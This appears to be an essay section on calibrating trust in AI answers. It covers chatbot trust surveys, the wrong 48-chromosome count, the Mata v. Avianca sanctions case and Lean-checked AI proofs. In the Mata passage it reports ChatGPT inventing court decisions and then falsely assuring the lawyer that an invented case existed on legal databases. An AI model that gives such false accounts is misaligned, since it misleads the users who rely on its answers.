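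Other differences in trust are harder to justify. Among people who often get health information from chatbots, 45% call it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who do so less often. Frequent users may have better products or ask easier questions. But people who already trust chatbots will also use them more, and someone who seldom checks the answers can use a chatbot for years without learning how often it is wrong. Trust also varies by country. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's survey, about a fifth of people trust chatbots' answers, over three times the share in Britain. Worse answers in Britain probably don't explain the gap, because the EBU study found that assistants linked to their sources more consistently in English than in other languages.

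People may be using the names of news organisations as a shortcut for judging AI answers. Another article by Reeves summarises a survey result in its title, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026). Relying on a good newspaper's name is sensible if the newspaper published the claim. But this shortcut would have misled many Gemini users in mid-2025, because Gemini credited broadcasters with claims that it didn't link to or that came from elsewhere.

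None of these surveys compares people's trust with the accuracy of a particular product on a particular topic. They mostly ask about "AI chatbots" as a group, although the EBU study found large differences between assistants and even larger ones between questions. A better study would ask users of each assistant how often they expect it to be right on topics such as tariffs and the World Cup, and then have experts grade its answers. In 2025, well-calibrated users would have trusted all four assistants much more on the World Cup than on tariffs. They would also have doubted Gemini's attributions but trusted its facts at least as much as ChatGPT's.

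## Case reports: a wrong chromosome count, invented court citations and machine-checked proofs

A case report can follow a wrong claim from its source to the people who relied on it, and show how it got past those who could have stopped it. An error rate doesn't show this, because it only measures how often people or chatbots go wrong. Like the case of the man who ate bromide, though, a case report can't show how common the outcome is.

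The three cases differ most in how hard the claim was to check. Counting human chromosomes took skill and good slides, but finding a court decision takes a few minutes. A program can check every step of some mathematical proofs.

### Painter and the 48 chromosomes

The story of the wrong human chromosome count is a popular example of a fallacious appeal to authority, but it is only partly right. In the usual telling, the American zoologist Theophilus Painter announced in 1923 that human cells have 24 pairs of chromosomes, the structures that carry the genes, and other scientists deferred to him until 1956, even when their own slides showed the right number, 23 pairs.

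According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, de Winiwarter reported 48 chromosomes in ovary cells and 47 in testis cells in 1912. Painter later found the Y chromosome, which de Winiwarter had missed, and concluded that both sexes have 48. At least 40 studies confirmed this number over the next 33 years, so a textbook author who wrote "48" in 1950 was relying on a whole field and not just on Painter.

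Painter also had better grounds for his count than most of his predecessors. Earlier guesses had ranged from 8 to 64 chromosomes, and the magazine Distillations credits him with a better way of counting. But he noted in 1923 that he saw only 46 in his best cells.

Forty confirmations would be overwhelming evidence if they were independent. Suppose the number could only be 46 or 48, and each study was 1.5 times as likely to report 48 if the true number was 48 as if it was 46. Forty independent reports of 48 would then multiply the odds of 48 by 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million. Since 48 was wrong, the studies almost certainly shared a source of error.

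Poor technique was part of the problem. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* says that even in 1949 nobody had a reliable method for examining human chromosomes. But it also says that clumped chromosomes had made early counts far too low, so clumping alone doesn't explain why so many people counted exactly two too many. They probably counted 48 because they expected to. Someone who can't tell whether a clump contains two chromosomes or three may well choose the number that brings the total to 48.

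Tjio and Levan (1956), working in Lund, Sweden, corrected the count in *The Chromosome Number of Man*. They found 46 chromosomes in 261 of 265 lung cells from four embryos. *The reversal of human phylogeny* lists the three techniques that made this possible: growing the cells in culture, using the drug colchicine to stop them dividing when their chromosomes were compact, and swelling them in a dilute solution.

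Tjio and Levan also give the best evidence that expectation had misled people. The previous spring, three colleagues had suspended a study of liver cells because they repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes and couldn't find all 48. Levan had once found a cell with 48 in one of his own cultures and assumed it was normal. Many photographs already published by other researchers fitted 46 better than 48.

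The liver counts were less than a year old, so they don't show that scientists had suppressed the right number for decades. Painter's remark about his best cells had been available for longer, as had some photographs in which anyone could have recounted the chromosomes.

The textbook author had no slides to count and was right to defer. The liver researchers had clear cells in front of them, which gave them a specific reason to think they could improve on the earlier counts. They were sensible to pause and look for a mistake, but publishing the discrepancy would have given other laboratories a reason to recount. Tjio and Levan did publish, but they reported 46 only for the tissue they had studied and wanted a new count in the cells that produce sperm before generalising to all human cells.

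This case shows that forty studies can agree and still be wrong, but it isn't evidence that scientific consensus is usually unreliable, because a correct count would never have become famous.

### The invented precedents in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the deadline under an international treaty. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents (earlier court decisions) showing that an airline's bankruptcy could extend the deadline. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what Schwartz did next.

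Schwartz had practised in state courts for about 30 years, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". When he first asked it to argue his point, it gave a general answer without citing any cases, but it made up cases when he asked for them.

Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca checked the style but didn't look up any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz after working with him for more than 25 years. But he knew that Schwartz didn't practise in federal court, so Schwartz's good record didn't cover this kind of work.

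Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in the research service, but this was poor evidence for the rest because ChatGPT had mixed real cases with invented ones. He also looked for a decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and couldn't find it. He told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. But the citation gave a volume and page of the Federal Reporter, a series of published decisions, and a different case appears there.

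Avianca's lawyers couldn't find most of the cases either, and told the court so on 15 March 2023. The judge couldn't find several of them and ordered copies. On 25 April, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted excerpts of decisions, six of which ChatGPT had written. Reading those six would have raised doubts. "Varghese" begins with one man's death and then describes another man being refused boarding on an overbooked flight. Another of the invented decisions cites itself as a precedent.

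Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main American legal databases. In May, Schwartz suggested that this answer had misled him before he submitted the cases. In June, he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. Castel treated the changing explanations as evidence of bad faith. It is therefore unclear whether ChatGPT's reassurance led to the filing.

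No matter when Schwartz asked for it, ChatGPT's reassurance didn't answer Walton's question about backup evidence, because a chatbot that had invented a case would probably also confirm that it was real. But Schwartz could have tested one of ChatGPT's claims, that the case was on Westlaw.

Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He didn't object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, and said that the record would have looked quite different if the two lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. Under the checking rule, the search was worth making, because it would have taken a few minutes and an error could lose the client his case.

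### More than 1,500 recorded cases

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists legal decisions from around the world that deal with material invented by AI tools. The list had 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025), about 712 by the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 1,545 by 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). It therefore grew by about five cases a day in the first months of 2026.

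Lawyers have this problem too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that lawyers were responsible for about 40% of the 1,058 American cases on the list at the start of June, and people representing themselves for about 60%.

These numbers can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases. Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, and the list leaves out invented cases that no court noticed. Some of the growth may also come from judges checking citations more closely.

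Courts have responded to invented citations in different ways. A British tribunal referred a lawyer to the profession's regulator in November 2025, and a Canadian tribunal found that a lawyer had cited a statute that did not exist. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

Checking that a citation is accurate takes more work than checking that the case exists. Some of the decisions that "Varghese" cited were real but didn't contain the quoted words or support the point. One was about punishing lawyers for misconduct. A search would have found these decisions, but someone had to read them to answer Walton's opinion question (what did the source really say?). This reading is still necessary with specialised tools that retrieve real documents. UNC Law Library cites a 2025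 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools.

Castel attached the text of "Varghese" to his order as an example, and Westlaw and Lexis both copied it into their databases, with working links to other invented cases. They removed the text within a few days, and now put a warning on decisions that discuss invented cases and try not to link the false citations. Only one other court has cited "Varghese" since, in a decision about a lawyer who had also cited invented cases.

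### What a proof checker verifies

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of proofs by an internal model. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) puts the number of major results at 372. One of them was the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

The conjecture is about puzzles with many unknowns, in which each rule links two of them so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that satisfying many such rules can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. For example, it can be hard to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from one in which at most 1% can. "Hard" here means that a fast method for this task would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have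 none.

Aaronson, who works in this field, was "pretty sure" of the proof a day later, although almost nobody seemed to have understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI and said that many of its citations were irrelevant.

Castel had made similar complaints about "Varghese", calling its legal analysis "gibberish". An expert's first impression of the text would therefore have been a poor way to tell the invented case from the correct proof. Checking them did work, because searches for "Varghese" found nothing, while the proof passed a check by a program called Lean.

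Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct. Mathematicians have also used proof checkers for their own results. Tom Hales wanted to convince the world that he had proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself that one of his results was right.

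A very simple theorem shows how the check works:

1. Someone writes the definitions in Lean. A whole number *n* is even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*.
2. They state the theorem: if *a* and *b* are even, then *a* + *b* is even.
3. They write the proof. If *a* = 2*j* and *b* = 2*k*, then *a* + *b* = 2(*j* + *k*), which is even.
4. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the basic axioms and theorems it has already checked. It accepts the proof only if all the steps pass.

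If the proof said 2(*j* − *k*) by mistake, the kernel would reject it. Such errors also happen in advanced work. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and corrected 14 the day after the release because of a sign error. Some results in the collection have no Lean version, and Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues". Readers should therefore check whether a result has a Lean version before trusting it as much as the Unique Games proof.

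When a proof passes, whether its steps are valid no longer depends on the writer's honesty or past record. Readers don't need to take OpenAI's word for the result of the check either, a point The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* makes about an earlier proof, which anyone could download and check. People who don't run Lean still rely on those who do, but a false report would be easy to expose. The kernel or the computer could also be faulty, which is why Scientific American says that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct.

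Machine-checking proofs works only for claims that follow from definitions and axioms. A patient can't use it to find out whether verapamil and Paxlovid interact, because that depends on what the drugs do in the body.

### Whether the theorem is the one announced

A valid proof can still prove the wrong thing if it rests on a faulty definition. Suppose someone defines *n* as even when *n* = 2*k*, but lets *k* be a fraction. Then 3 = 2 × 1.5 counts as even, and Lean will accept a proof that 3 is even, although the theorem is not about even numbers in the usual sense.

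SiliconANGLE (2026) therefore notes that a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement matches the problem it is supposed to solve. The questions that remain for people can be separated from the one that Lean answers:

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | Lean's kernel |
| Do the definitions and the theorem say what its authors claim? | People who know the subject |
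| Does the paper credit earlier work? | People who know the literature |
| Is the result important? | People who work in the field |

Matching the statement to the problem was especially hard for quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's model produced such a proof in October 2026. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, then examined it.

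*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes an examination of OpenAI's formal proof. A computer could check that the proof was valid, so Douglas and colleagues didn't need to do that by hand. Early in November, they were comparing its definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They concluded that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it built on.

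Someone who accepts this result relies on Lean for the steps and on the committee for their meaning. Relying on the committee is an argument from expert opinion, but a strong one. Its five members are experts in the right field, their tests could have failed, and they criticised the submission where they thought it fell short. But they worked together, so their agreement counts for less than five separate reviews would.

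Until late November, few others could check the committee's judgement, because the committee was withholding the material during its review. Critics objected. Douglas and colleagues still think a short review before release is useful, since it lets readers see at once what a proof does and doesn't establish. But they decided that the physics community should set the policy, and on 25 November they released the remaining material, marked as unassessed. Other specialists can now look for any gap between the formal theorem and the physics.

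The statement of the Unique Games Conjecture should be easier to check, because it concerns finite puzzles and a standard definition of computational difficulty. Huxiu reports that Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two students rushed out a 95-page proof of a weaker result, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, after hearing rumours of OpenAI's result in September. Their proof gives some independent support to the same picture of which problems are hard, but it can't show that OpenAI's formal statement correctly expresses the conjecture. A complexity theorist has to check that by reading the definitions in the Lean file, which is much less work than understanding the whole proof.
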